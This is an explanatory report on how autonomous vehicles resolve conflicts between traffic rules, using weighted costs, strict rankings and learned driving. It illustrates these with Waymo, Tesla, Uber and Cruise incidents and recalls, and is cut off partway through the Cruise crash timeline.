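This invented example adds a probability to the earlier toy cost function. Suppose the penalty for impeding a bus is 10 times the estimated probability that the car is impeding it, and the penalty for passing a stopped school bus is 4.

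| Estimated probability of impeding | Cost of waiting | Cost of passing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 4 | Wait |
| 0.4 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 0.6 | 6 | 4 | Drive off |

If new prediction software raises the estimate from 0.1 to 0.6, the car drives past the bus, although nobody has changed a rule or a weight. The new estimate may even be more accurate. The weight of 4 was always too low, but it did no harm while the estimates stayed below 0.4.

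The main advantage of weights is that they let a planner consider how far it would fall short of each rule or goal. It can accept a slightly late arrival to give a cyclist more room, or cross a lane line by a few centimetres to avoid a pothole, without a separate rule for every combination. A single total is also easy for a computer to minimise.

The weakness is that enough of something minor can outweigh something serious. Raising the penalty for passing the bus to 11 would fix the invented example, because the penalty for impeding traffic never exceeds 10. But if an engineer later adds a penalty of 3 for delay, the total for waiting can reach 13, and the car may again pass the bus. Engineers have to check each new penalty against all the others.

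### The school bus recall of December 2025

The real case had the same structure. Waymo's feature for staying out of buses' way caused no known trouble at school buses until a new prediction method made cars classify themselves as blocking one. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, a car yielding to a school bus could also start moving because it classified itself as blocking some other priority vehicle. The new method came in a software release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

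Waymo's monitoring picked up the incident of September 22, for which police issued no citation. The first of the 12 citations followed three days later. In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that the cars were passing school buses more often, traced the behaviour and wrote a correction. On October 30 the company's Field Safety Committee decided to release it ahead of the normal schedule. The cars received the correction in stages between November 5 and 17, and the last citation dates from November 14. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on December 2, after reviewing, among other things, how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The company filed its report on December 10.

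The defect therefore lasted about two months, from broad deployment to the end of the repair. All 3,067 cars with the affected software had it because they ran the same planner, whereas one human driver's misjudgment of a school bus doesn't spread to other drivers.

Waymo said its new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way for other vehicles over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The company did not mention withdrawing the new prediction method. In terms of the invented example, it appears to have kept the 0.6 and changed how the car weighed it. It may have used a larger weight, a fixed ranking or something else. Of these, a larger weight would be the easiest for a later release to undo. Incidents continued after the repair, and *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reported a new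 federal inquiry into whether it had worked.

### What a set of weights implies

Engineers can test weights before a car moves by working out which drives would score best. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) did this for research on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, so the results apply to cost functions too.

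Their simplest check compared a car that drives normally until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the second, but seven of the nine published reward functions that the researchers could evaluate gave the first a higher score.

This mistake is easy to make. Suppose, in another invented example, that a car earns one point per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and loses three points for a crash. Crashing halfway scores 5 − 3 = 2, while staying parked scores zero. Raising the penalty to 10 points lowers the crash's score to −5, so staying parked now scores higher. But a car that crashed halfway on two out of every three trips would earn 10 points on the good trip and lose 5 on each of the others, for a total of zero, the same score as staying parked.

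If a car earns one point per kilometre and loses C points per crash, its total falls to zero when it averages one crash every C kilometres. To rule out anything worse than one crash every million kilometres, the designer has to set the penalty at a million points, a number few people would guess.

Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even rate for the nine reward functions. Even the strictest function allowed a crash rate about 2,000 times the researchers' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from work on a racing game, so it is unfair to judge that one by real-world standards. The results also don't show how crashes are weighted in commercial robotaxi software.

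The researchers also found that 13 of the 19 publications they surveyed rewarded particular ways of driving as well as results. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. All eight teams that explained how they chose their weights had adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove well enough. Weights chosen this way may suit only the situations in which the team tested them.

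One argument for small crash penalties during training is that software penalized too heavily for each crash may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answered that designers can start with a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. They also proposed expressing the whole reward in money, which would give every item a common unit, though someone would still have to assign a monetary value to a child's injury.

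### Strict ranking

Another way to settle conflicts is to rank the rules, so that a lower rule counts only when the higher ones are tied. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, developed this approach for the cars of nuTonomy, a self-driving company then owned by the supplier Aptiv.

In a rulebook, each rule is a score for how badly a drive breaks it, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule could give 1 to any drive that exceeds the limit, but if a car had to speed briefly, slowing down again would not improve its score. Censi and colleagues preferred to count the seconds spent above the limit, or to multiply that time by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggested using the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies as the score, so that a car unable to avoid a crash would still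 brake as hard as it could.

The planner compares two drives on the highest rule and takes the one with the lower score. It compares them on the next rule only if they tie. In the invented school bus example, if "stay stopped for the bus" ranks above "do not impede", waiting scores 0 on the top rule and passing scores 1. The car waits whether the probability of impeding is 0.1, 0.6 or 1, so the change in the prediction software would have had no effect.

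If the order of the two rules were reversed, the car would drive off even at 0.1, because any chance of impeding the bus would outweigh the stop. A strict ranking therefore protects against changing estimates only if its order is right. But an engineer, a regulator or a judge can read that order directly, which is hard to do with a long list of weights.

A rulebook can also leave some rules unranked, so a national authority could rank the most important ones and let manufacturers rank the rest. Rules of equal rank can be combined in a weighted sum, which keeps the flexibility of weights for matters such as comfort. A new rule added at the bottom of the ranking can only break ties, but one inserted higher up may reverse earlier decisions.

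Censi and colleagues tested how much the order of the rules matters by feeding their planner false data showing that two slow oncoming vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's lane and one in the opposite lane. The car was doing 9.5 m/s (21 mph) and the researchers had limited its braking, so it could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before the impact. When collisions that would be its own fault ranked above those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there at a higher expected speed. A company might prefer the second result in court, but the people in the two vehicles probably would not. Censi and colleagues argued that the public, rather than engineers, should set priorities for safety and liability through national or global regulation.

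The strongest argument against strict ranking is that no gain on a lower rule can justify breaking a higher one. If a school bus breaks down with its lights flashing, a car that ranks the stop rule highest will wait behind it for hours, even with an ambulance stuck behind the car. In Texas the bus driver can wave the car on, but the Georgia subsection has no such provision, so someone has to foresee the case and write an exception.

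A related problem is that setting off always carries some risk of a collision, perhaps one in ten million, while staying parked carries less. A car that ranked minimizing this risk above everything else would never leave its parking space. Designers can avoid this by treating all risks below some threshold as equal, but choosing the threshold is much like choosing a weight.

The size of the rulebook is a practical concern. In 2019 nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering Massachusetts or Singapore completely would take about 200 rules in about a dozen ranked groups, including rare rules such as not scaring farm animals.

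*ScenicRules* (2026) is a benchmark that tests driving software in simulation against rulebooks, using signal temporal logic to measure the degree of each violation. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) uses the same logic in a planner that ranks rules in a strict order. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) instead adjusts the rules themselves when they conflict. A compromise is Pareto-optimal if no rule can be better satisfied without making another less satisfied. Many compromises usually meet that test, so someone still has to choose among them.

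### Learning from human driving

The law leaves out much of good driving, such as how much room to leave beside a parked van in Boston or how long to wait before edging forward at a busy junction. Software can learn such habits from recordings of people driving. Censi and colleagues wrote the safety rules at the top of their rulebook by hand, but even they wanted to learn the lower rules from data, including the distance a car keeps from obstacles, so that the car would fit in with local drivers.

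When one network learns all of driving from human examples, it also learns to break the rules people break, such as the ban on passing stopped school buses. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *DPS Bolsters Efforts to Increase School Bus Safety* (2018) counted 1,394 citations and 685 warnings for this offence from the Texas Highway Patrol in 2017 and part of 2018, and troopers see only a fraction of the cases. In the January 2026 incident in Austin, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car. A system that copied typical drivers there would have passed it too. Developers can remove bad examples from the training data, but they first have to define what counts as bad, which again requires writing the rule.

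Comparisons with human drivers have the same problem. Axios reported that when Waymo announced the recall, the company said its November update had already made its cars better than people at these encounters. That may be true, but the law requires every driver to stop, and a car can do better than the average human driver while still passing some buses.

One compromise is to let a learned system propose actions and a formal check reject the unlawful ones. *SanDRA* (2025) applies this to a language model that makes driving decisions. It combines each proposed action with traffic rules written in temporal logic, and a separate program verifies the result. One of these rules is the German requirement to keep enough distance to stop if the car ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* does not rely on putting the rules in the model's instructions, because the model might misinterpret them and compliance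 would depend on its unstated reasoning. Such a check can stop the car from carrying out an unlawful action that the model has learned to propose, but it covers only the rules that someone has formalised, and it depends on the same cameras and maps as the rest of the car.

### Rolling through stop signs

In October 2020, Tesla released a "rolling stop" feature to early users of its Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver assistance system. The feature deliberately copied a common human habit by letting a car pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every driver faces a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph.

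Tesla listed seven conditions for the function in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The owner had to have enabled it in the settings, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. The car had to detect no relevant moving cars nearby, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition was not met, the car came to a full stop.

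This rule is clear and checkable as engineering, but it allows an exception that traffic law does not. In Texas, for example, a driver at a stop sign may enter the junction only after stopping. The software worked as Tesla intended, but Tesla's requirements did not match the law.

Tesla met with NHTSA twice in January 2022 and agreed to recall 53,822 cars and disable the feature with a software update. It knew of no crashes or injuries. Chief executive Elon Musk wrote that "there were no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear (Insurance Journal, 2022), but the limit in the filing was nearly three times that speed.

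Musk's argument is partly right, because a slow roll through an empty junction harms nobody. But the car had to judge for itself whether the junction was empty. A full stop is most useful when the car judges wrongly, because it gives the cameras and the driver more time to spot someone they have missed.

Removing one deliberate exception in the earlier recall did not make the system obey the rule reliably. In February 2023 Tesla issued a recall again, this time for all 362,758 vehicles with the Beta software. According to Fortune (2023), regulators' examples of unsafe behaviour included incomplete stops and driving straight on from a turn-only lane, and the cars did not always follow speed limits.

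A more recent complaint concerns Tesla's robotaxis, which have no driver responsible for correcting them. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a petition alleging that they exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos and reported no crashes. On October 9, 2026, the agency began evaluating the petition, which covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, to decide whether to grant it. If the allegation is correct, investigators would need to find out whether the cars missed the signs, had the wrong hours for the zone, or recognised the limit and exceeded it anyway.

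## Recognising hazards and signals and choosing the response

A car that speeds through a school zone may have any of three faults. A bystander couldn't tell them apart, but engineers would have to repair a different part of the software for each.

In a detection fault, the software misses an object or detects it too late for the car to respond. In an interpretation fault, the software detects the object but gives it the wrong label or predicts the wrong movement. For example, a delivery robot might detect a traffic light but mistake red for green. In a priority fault, the software identifies the object well enough but treats it as less important than it is. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes what appears to be a priority fault, in which Waymo's cars on faster roads could detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping.

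Investigators can often tell from the car's logs which fault occurred. Detection faults are the hardest to establish because the log has no entry for an object the car missed, so investigators need video or a witness to show that it was there. Outsiders seldom see the logs, but the crash that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 is an exception.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. Uber's software was driving, and the safety operator behind the wheel was looking down until about a second before the impact.

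The NTSB's final report sets out what the software recorded as the SUV approached:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
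| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path |

Radar detected Herzberg in the dark at about 350 feet (107 metres), and no sensor reported a failure. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and each wrong label led it to predict her path incorrectly as she walked across the road. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and that an unknown object was stationary.

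Relabelling Herzberg made the software's predictions worse. The software normally predicted an object's path from its label and past positions, and two positions a second apart would have shown her moving towards the SUV's lane. But whenever her label changed, the software treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions. It then had no evidence that she was moving, so it usually went back to predicting that she was stationary.

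Uber had also made no provision in its software for people crossing away from crosswalks. The software could predict such a crossing only from the person's movement, and only if it kept labelling them a pedestrian. Yet Uber knew that people crossed this way. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and operator training covered such crossings.

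Herzberg was crossing illegally, and the NTSB thought drug use might have impaired her judgment. The agency still concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk the company should have anticipated.

### The last second and a half

At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the SUV's path, and the software planned to steer around her to the right. At 1.2 seconds, that plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that increased by more than 5 m/s² every second.

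Uber's design then called for "action suppression". For one second, or until the operator took over, the software withheld emergency braking while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when that second began. When the second ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The SUV was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit Herzberg.

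A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that the earlier mistakes contributed more to her death than the delay did. When the software registered the emergency, the SUV was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Braking at 7 m/s² from that instant would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. But a limit on how fast braking could build up meant the SUV needed 1.4 seconds to reach that level, so it would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

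The software first labelled her a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, when the SUV was about 50 metres away. The SUV could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within both limits, so a correct prediction at that point would probably have saved her.

The SUV could also brake harder than Uber's software allowed. Tempe police calculated that it could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road. At that rate, it would have needed about 21 metres to stop from 43 mph if the brakes had taken full effect at once, slightly less than the distance left when the emergency began.

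Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, but the system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's crossing, assuming perfect sensors. Its system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

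After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes. The new version also brakes as hard as its limits allow even if it cannot avoid the collision. Fortune (2019) reported that, according to Uber, this version would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. That would have left ample room to stop. But Uber had already studied this crash in detail, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

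### False alarms and missed hazards

Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because it was concerned about false alarms, in which the software reports a hazard that isn't there and the car brakes hard or swerves unnecessarily. The concern was reasonable, because a cloud of steam or a stray reflection can briefly look like an obstacle, and the driver behind does not expect a sudden stop on an empty road. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the back of the test car. The NTSB does not say how many followed unnecessary braking.

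Suppose a fleet's software raises 1,000 emergency alarms in a year, and 10 of them are real. If the cars brake immediately every time, they will make 990 needless hard stops. Most false alarms vanish quickly, so waiting one second might cut the needless stops to 50. But in each of the 10 real emergencies, a car travelling at 43 mph would go another 19 metres before braking.

A simple formula compares the two errors. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, M the harm from ignoring a real hazard, and F the harm from braking for a false one. The car should brake when

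p × M > (1 − p) × F

In the example, p is 1% when an alarm begins, so immediate braking is right if ignoring a real hazard is more than 99 times as harmful as a needless hard stop. Ignoring the hazard is almost certainly that much worse if the object may be a pedestrian, but probably not if it may be an empty cardboard box and a truck is close behind the car. Because M depends on what the object is, a wrong label can produce the wrong response even if the engineers have set every weight sensibly.

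A car can also brake gently while it checks, which does little harm if the alarm is false. Uber's software added no braking for the hazard during the second in which it suppressed its response. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression may be reasonable in a system that is still being developed and is bound to make errors. It objected more strongly to combining the delay with a design that did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable. The risk of false alarms makes it difficult to justify that part of the design, because by then the software had spent a second checking and still predicted a collision.

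### Three Waymo recalls

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Reports 24E-013* (2024), *24E-049* (2024) and *25E-034* (2025) describe three Waymo recalls that involved ordinary objects in unusual positions. Nobody was hurt in the collisions, and Waymo had updated every affected car before it filed the reports.

| | Towed pickup | Utility pole | Gates and chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date filed | February 16, 2024 | June 10, 2024 | May 12, 2025 |
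| Vehicles affected | 444 | 672 | 1,212 |
| Collisions | 2 | 1 | 16 |
| Defect, according to Waymo | Wrong prediction of a towed vehicle's motion | Low "damage score" for the pole, and no hard road edge on the map | How the car detected the barrier "or" how it responded |
| Repair | New software, December 20, 2023 to January 12, 2024 | New software and map, completed June 6, 2024 | New software, November 7 to December 26, 2024 |
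| Type of fault | Interpretation | Probably priority | Unclear |

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along the centre turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, partly in the next lane. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

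According to Silicon Republic's *Waymo issues software recall after two cars hit the same truck*, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, blamed the wrong prediction on a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. Waymo has not published its prediction method, but one plausible explanation is that the software predicted each vehicle's path from the direction it pointed. This usually works, but it would wrongly predict that an angled pickup would leave its lane. At 10 m/s, a vehicle travelling at 20 degrees to the road would move almost seven metres sideways in two seconds, or about two lanes. The towed pickup stayed at its angle and continued straight ahead.

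Waymo called such encounters "exceptionally rare", although two of its cars had hit the same unusually towed pickup within minutes. The tow was rare, but both cars that met it ran the same software, so they could fail in the same way. A risk estimate that treated the two collisions as independent would have given the second almost no chance of happening.

On May 21, 2024, a Waymo car with no passengers hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. Waymo listed four conditions for such a crash. The pole had to stand within the road, with no hard edge on the map between it and the driveable surface, and it had to be in the car's intended path. The car's perception system had to give the pole a low damage score, and there had to be nothing else nearby that the car would avoid.

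Waymo did not define the damage score in its filing, but the name suggests an estimate of the harm from hitting an object. Without such an estimate, a car would swerve around every plastic bag. On an invented scale, a bag might score 1 and a pole 1,000. If the planner multiplies the score by the probability of contact, the expected damage is 1 for certain contact with the bag and 10 for a 1% chance of hitting the pole. If the pole also scored 1, the planner would try no harder to avoid it than to avoid the bag.

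Waymo did not report how the software classified the pole, so the fault may have begun with a wrong label. Most streets would not have revealed the fault, because poles usually stand behind a kerb that keeps the car away from them. Waymo changed how the software responds to poles and marked hard edges around them on the map. The map change gives some protection if the software misjudges another pole, but only where the map is correct.

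**Gates and chains.** Eight days before the pole crash, NHTSA opened an investigation into 22 incidents in which Waymo cars had crashed or appeared to break traffic law. The agency then asked Waymo about seven collisions with gates or chains between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo reported nine more, the last on December 11, 2024.

The two explanations in Waymo's filing, detection and response, are both plausible. A chain across a driveway is hard to detect. Lidar pulses sent out 0.1 degrees apart are about five centimetres apart at a distance of 30 metres, so few may hit a chain one centimetre thick. A gate is easier to see but harder to respond to, because some gates open as a car approaches and others stay shut. A car that treated every closed gate as permanently shut would turn away from many parking garages. Waymo did not say how many of the 16 collisions each explanation accounts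 for. It also left the cause open in its NHTSA filing on freeway construction zones.

The company wrote that its new software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of hitting gates and chains, but gave no collision rates from before and after the update. The last collision happened while the company was still rolling out the update to its fleet, and it is unclear from the filing whether that car already had it.

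NHTSA closed its investigation of Waymo in July 2025, citing the pole and gate recalls, according to *Waymo self-driving vehicle investigation closed by NHTSA* (2025). The incidents had included collisions with "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". This is a fair standard for judging the result, but it does not identify the fault. A lidar may barely detect a chain that a person can see clearly, and the planner may fail to account for a pole that the sensors have measured accurately.

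### Officers directing traffic by hand

On November 19, 2026, Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles over their response to people directing traffic. Rivers noted that this was apparently the whole fleet. Cars with software older than the September 17, 2026 release could stop for an officer's hand signals but then fail to stay stopped, and might enter the intersection without permission, according to a summary of NHTSA's recall notice by the Chinese news outlet 界面 (Jiemian) in *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026).

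The recall followed a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A Waymo car had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo completed the software update on November 6, so the update took about seven weeks to reach every car if it began with the September release.

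A car that stops for a hand signal has detected the officer and interpreted the signal correctly. The collision suggests that the software then failed to retain the instruction once the officer was out of sight. Uber's software had a similar weakness in Tempe, where it stopped using Herzberg's past positions each time it changed its classification of her.

The school bus rule has the same form as a rule for officers: if an officer signals the car to stop, it must stay stopped until released. An engineer could easily write a weaker rule, under which the car stops only while its sensors show a stop signal. In this invented example, the two rules give different results:

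| Second | What the sensors show | Stop only during the signal | Stay stopped until released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The officer raises a palm towards the car | Stop | Stop |
| 2 | The officer turns to face other traffic | Go | Stay |
| 3 | A van hides the officer | Go | Stay |
| 4 | The officer waves the car on | Go | Go |

Waymo has not said whether its software used anything like the weaker rule. The stricter rule also has a drawback, because if the officer leaves while the van is in the way, the car will wait for a release that never comes. Engineers could add a time limit, but a short one would bring back the original fault and a long one could leave the car blocking the intersection. The car could also contact a remote assistant, but the assistant may not have a better view of the officer than the car's cameras do.

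Even deciding what counts as a signal is difficult. A school bus has standard lights that are either on or off, but officers' gestures vary, and their meaning depends on whom the officer is facing. A raised palm may be meant to stop one line of cars while drivers on the cross street should keep moving.

The software also has to judge who is entitled to direct the car. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what should happen if someone who isn't a police officer waves the car through a red light. If the car obeyed anyone, a prankster could make it run the light. A car that obeyed only people in police uniform might ignore a road worker with real authority. As a compromise, the car could accept "stop" from almost anyone but "go" only from people with recognisable authority, since stopping is usually safer. Pranksters could still stop the car, though, and a stopped car can block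 an ambulance.

Police can also direct traffic with a vehicle. In a rolling roadblock, a California patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights on, and drivers should stay behind it. Rivers reported that in one of these roadblocks, in November 2026, a Waymo car tried to overtake the patrol car and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Hogan wrote that the weaving was confusing at first for a human driver too, but that the driver needed only common sense to know to slow down and stay back. People can often work out what an officer wants without having learned the signal, but a system that only matches what it sees to a fixed list of gestures cannot.

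The recalls of 2025 and 2026 show that deployed robotaxis still made mistakes with unusual objects and hand signals, but they do not show how often. Waymo's filing does not give the number of gates and chains its cars encountered, so the rate of collisions with them cannot be calculated. The 16 collisions would be about one in 60 encounters if there had been 1,000, and one in 6,250 if there had been 100,000. A useful measure for hand signals would be the number of errors per thousand intersections where an officer was directing traffic, including errors that did not lead to a collision.

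Obeying an officer can also conflict with the limits on where a car may drive. Hogan raises the case of police sending a robotaxi on a detour that leads onto a highway it isn't allowed to use. Obeying would take the car outside its operational design domain, but refusing may block the road the officer is trying to clear.

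## Deciding where the vehicle may drive and how it should stop

A robotaxi reaches the edge of its operational design domain when, for example, a police officer directs it towards a highway it isn't approved for. The maker has to decide where the domain ends and what the car should do there, which is usually to stop. Both decisions have gone wrong. In 2026 a Waymo car detected floodwater but still drove into it. In 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, stopped after a collision and then started moving again with a woman underneath it.

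### Writing and enforcing the limits

The conditions in an operational design domain typically cover the roads the company has mapped, the highest speed limit, the weather and the time of day. The vehicle may drive only when all the conditions are met. A hypothetical robotaxi might be allowed to drive on mapped city streets with speed limits up to 45 mph, by day or night, in light rain but not in snow or thick fog.

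The company can enforce these limits at three points. Its dispatch system can keep cars parked when a storm is coming. Its maps can mark roads as closed, so the car never plans a route along them. The car can also check conditions such as visibility as it drives, and end the trip if they get too bad. Dispatch and maps rely on information gathered in advance, so they can't protect against a hazard that nobody has reported.

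A narrow domain is easier to verify because it contains fewer situations. Suppose engineers distinguish five types of road, four kinds of weather, day and night, and three levels of traffic. That makes 5 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 120 combinations to test. A domain limited to two types of road in dry weather and daylight, with the same three levels of traffic, has only six. Adding a fifth kind of weather to the wide domain would add 30.

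A wide domain is more useful, since people need to travel in the rain and after dark. It is also safer in one way, because the car reaches the limits of the domain less often. If a car may drive only in light rain and the rain turns heavy halfway through a trip, the car has to respond in heavy rain. The company has avoided verifying that the car can drive in heavy rain, but it still has to verify that the car can stop safely in it.

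### The flood recall of 2026

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the car detected water it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The flood swept it into Salado Creek, where it remained for days, Electrek (2026) reported. Nobody was hurt. Another Waymo car had been in a flood-related incident in the city about two weeks earlier.

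Slowing down is a reasonable compromise for many hazards, because a collision at 10 mph does less harm than one at 40, but a slow car can still float in deep water. If a car's underside measures eight square metres, every 10 centimetres of water above it provides about 800 kilograms of lift. A car weighing 2,400 kilograms would float once the water was about 30 centimetres above its underside, and it would lose its grip on the road before that.

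Waymo's report limits the defect to "higher speed roadways" and gives no cause for it. The software may have given more weight to keeping the vehicle moving on these roads because stopping in a fast lane risks a collision from behind.

The recall covered all 3,791 Waymo vehicles that could operate without a driver. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated May 11, classed these restrictions as an interim remedy.

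Waymo has not published its exact restrictions, but an invented version shows how such a rule can fail:

closed = flood alert ∧ road marked as flood-prone ∧ speed limit of at least 40 mph

This rule closes a low-lying underpass on a fast road once an alert is out. The underpass stays open if the storm arrives before the alert, or if a water main bursts on a dry day. The rule also closes the underpass during alerts when no flood follows.

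Waymo said that during a storm in Atlanta on May 20, its cars encountered flooding before the National Weather Service had warned of it. The local newspaper AJC (2026) reported that one car needed recovery and "a handful" of others were delayed. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to a flood from something like a burst water main.

Rachael Knudsen, one of the paper's videographers, was riding in a Waymo car that got stuck three times, turning a 20-minute commute into two and a half hours. The car first turned into a flooded church car park while trying to pull over for safety. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Then, under a bridge, it took the lane with more water while other cars were getting through in the next lane. Knudsen's account suggests a different fault from the one in San Antonio, where the car slowed down.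 Her car may not have detected the water on the flooded road, or may have badly misjudged its depth.

Waymo then stopped service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. With San Antonio closed since late April, service was now paused in five of the company's 11 cities. In TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith called the pause right in the short term, but argued that a robotaxi service must eventually work in bad weather because the rest of the world does. Robotaxis that avoid floods collect little data on how to drive safely near them. Smith said Waymo needed data on these situations, probably from a lot of supervised driving.

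On May 21 Waymo was still working on further software updates for flooded roads, and it is unclear whether a final remedy has followed. Waymo also first responded to its construction zone defect by limiting where its vehicles could drive, in this case by restricting freeway driving, according to NHTSA. A regulator can impose such limits too, as California did when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways before the November recall described by Chen (2026) in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

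### The minimal risk condition

Despite its name, a "minimal risk condition" does not require the lowest risk available. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that the stop only has to reduce the risk of a crash. Under this definition, a car stopped on a railway crossing might arguably qualify.

Cruise had a more detailed scheme for faults in its own equipment. It ranked them by how much driving ability the car had left:

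| Level | Fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless | Carry on until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return for repair |
| 3 | Fault that threatens the ability to drive | Pull over to a safe place and park |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually while steering away from places such as intersections |
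| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

This ranking makes sense, because a car that can barely steer shouldn't try to cross two lanes to reach the kerb. But it describes only the state of the car. The best place to stop also depends on what is around the car, and neither "stop" nor "pull over" is right everywhere:

| Situation | Stop in the lane | Pull over |
|---|---|---|
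| A person may be under the car | Avoids further injury | May drag the person |
| Water covers the road ahead | Works if the car is still on dry ground | May lead into deeper water |
| The car is in a fast freeway lane | Exposes it to traffic from behind | Safer if there is a clear shoulder |
| An ambulance is behind the car | Blocks the ambulance | Lets it through if there is room |

Cruise wrote separate rules for what its cars should do after a collision. Those rules failed in San Francisco on October 2, 2023.

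### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

Most of the public evidence about this crash comes from two documents that Cruise (2024) filed with California's Public Utilities Commission: an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise paid for both. Stanford CIS (2024), a blog at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, criticised the heavy redactions in Exponent's analysis. Koopman advised readers to assume that both documents showed Cruise in the best possible light. Any such slant makes their findings against the company more credible.

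At 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a green light, the Cruise car in the lane nearer the kerb. A woman had started crossing on the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The times below count from when the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk, in the Cruise car's lane | 5.5 |
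| −5.3 | She leaves that lane and walks into the Nissan's | 13.5 |
| −4.7 | She pauses in front of the Nissan, blocked by oncoming traffic | About 15 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead | 18.4 |
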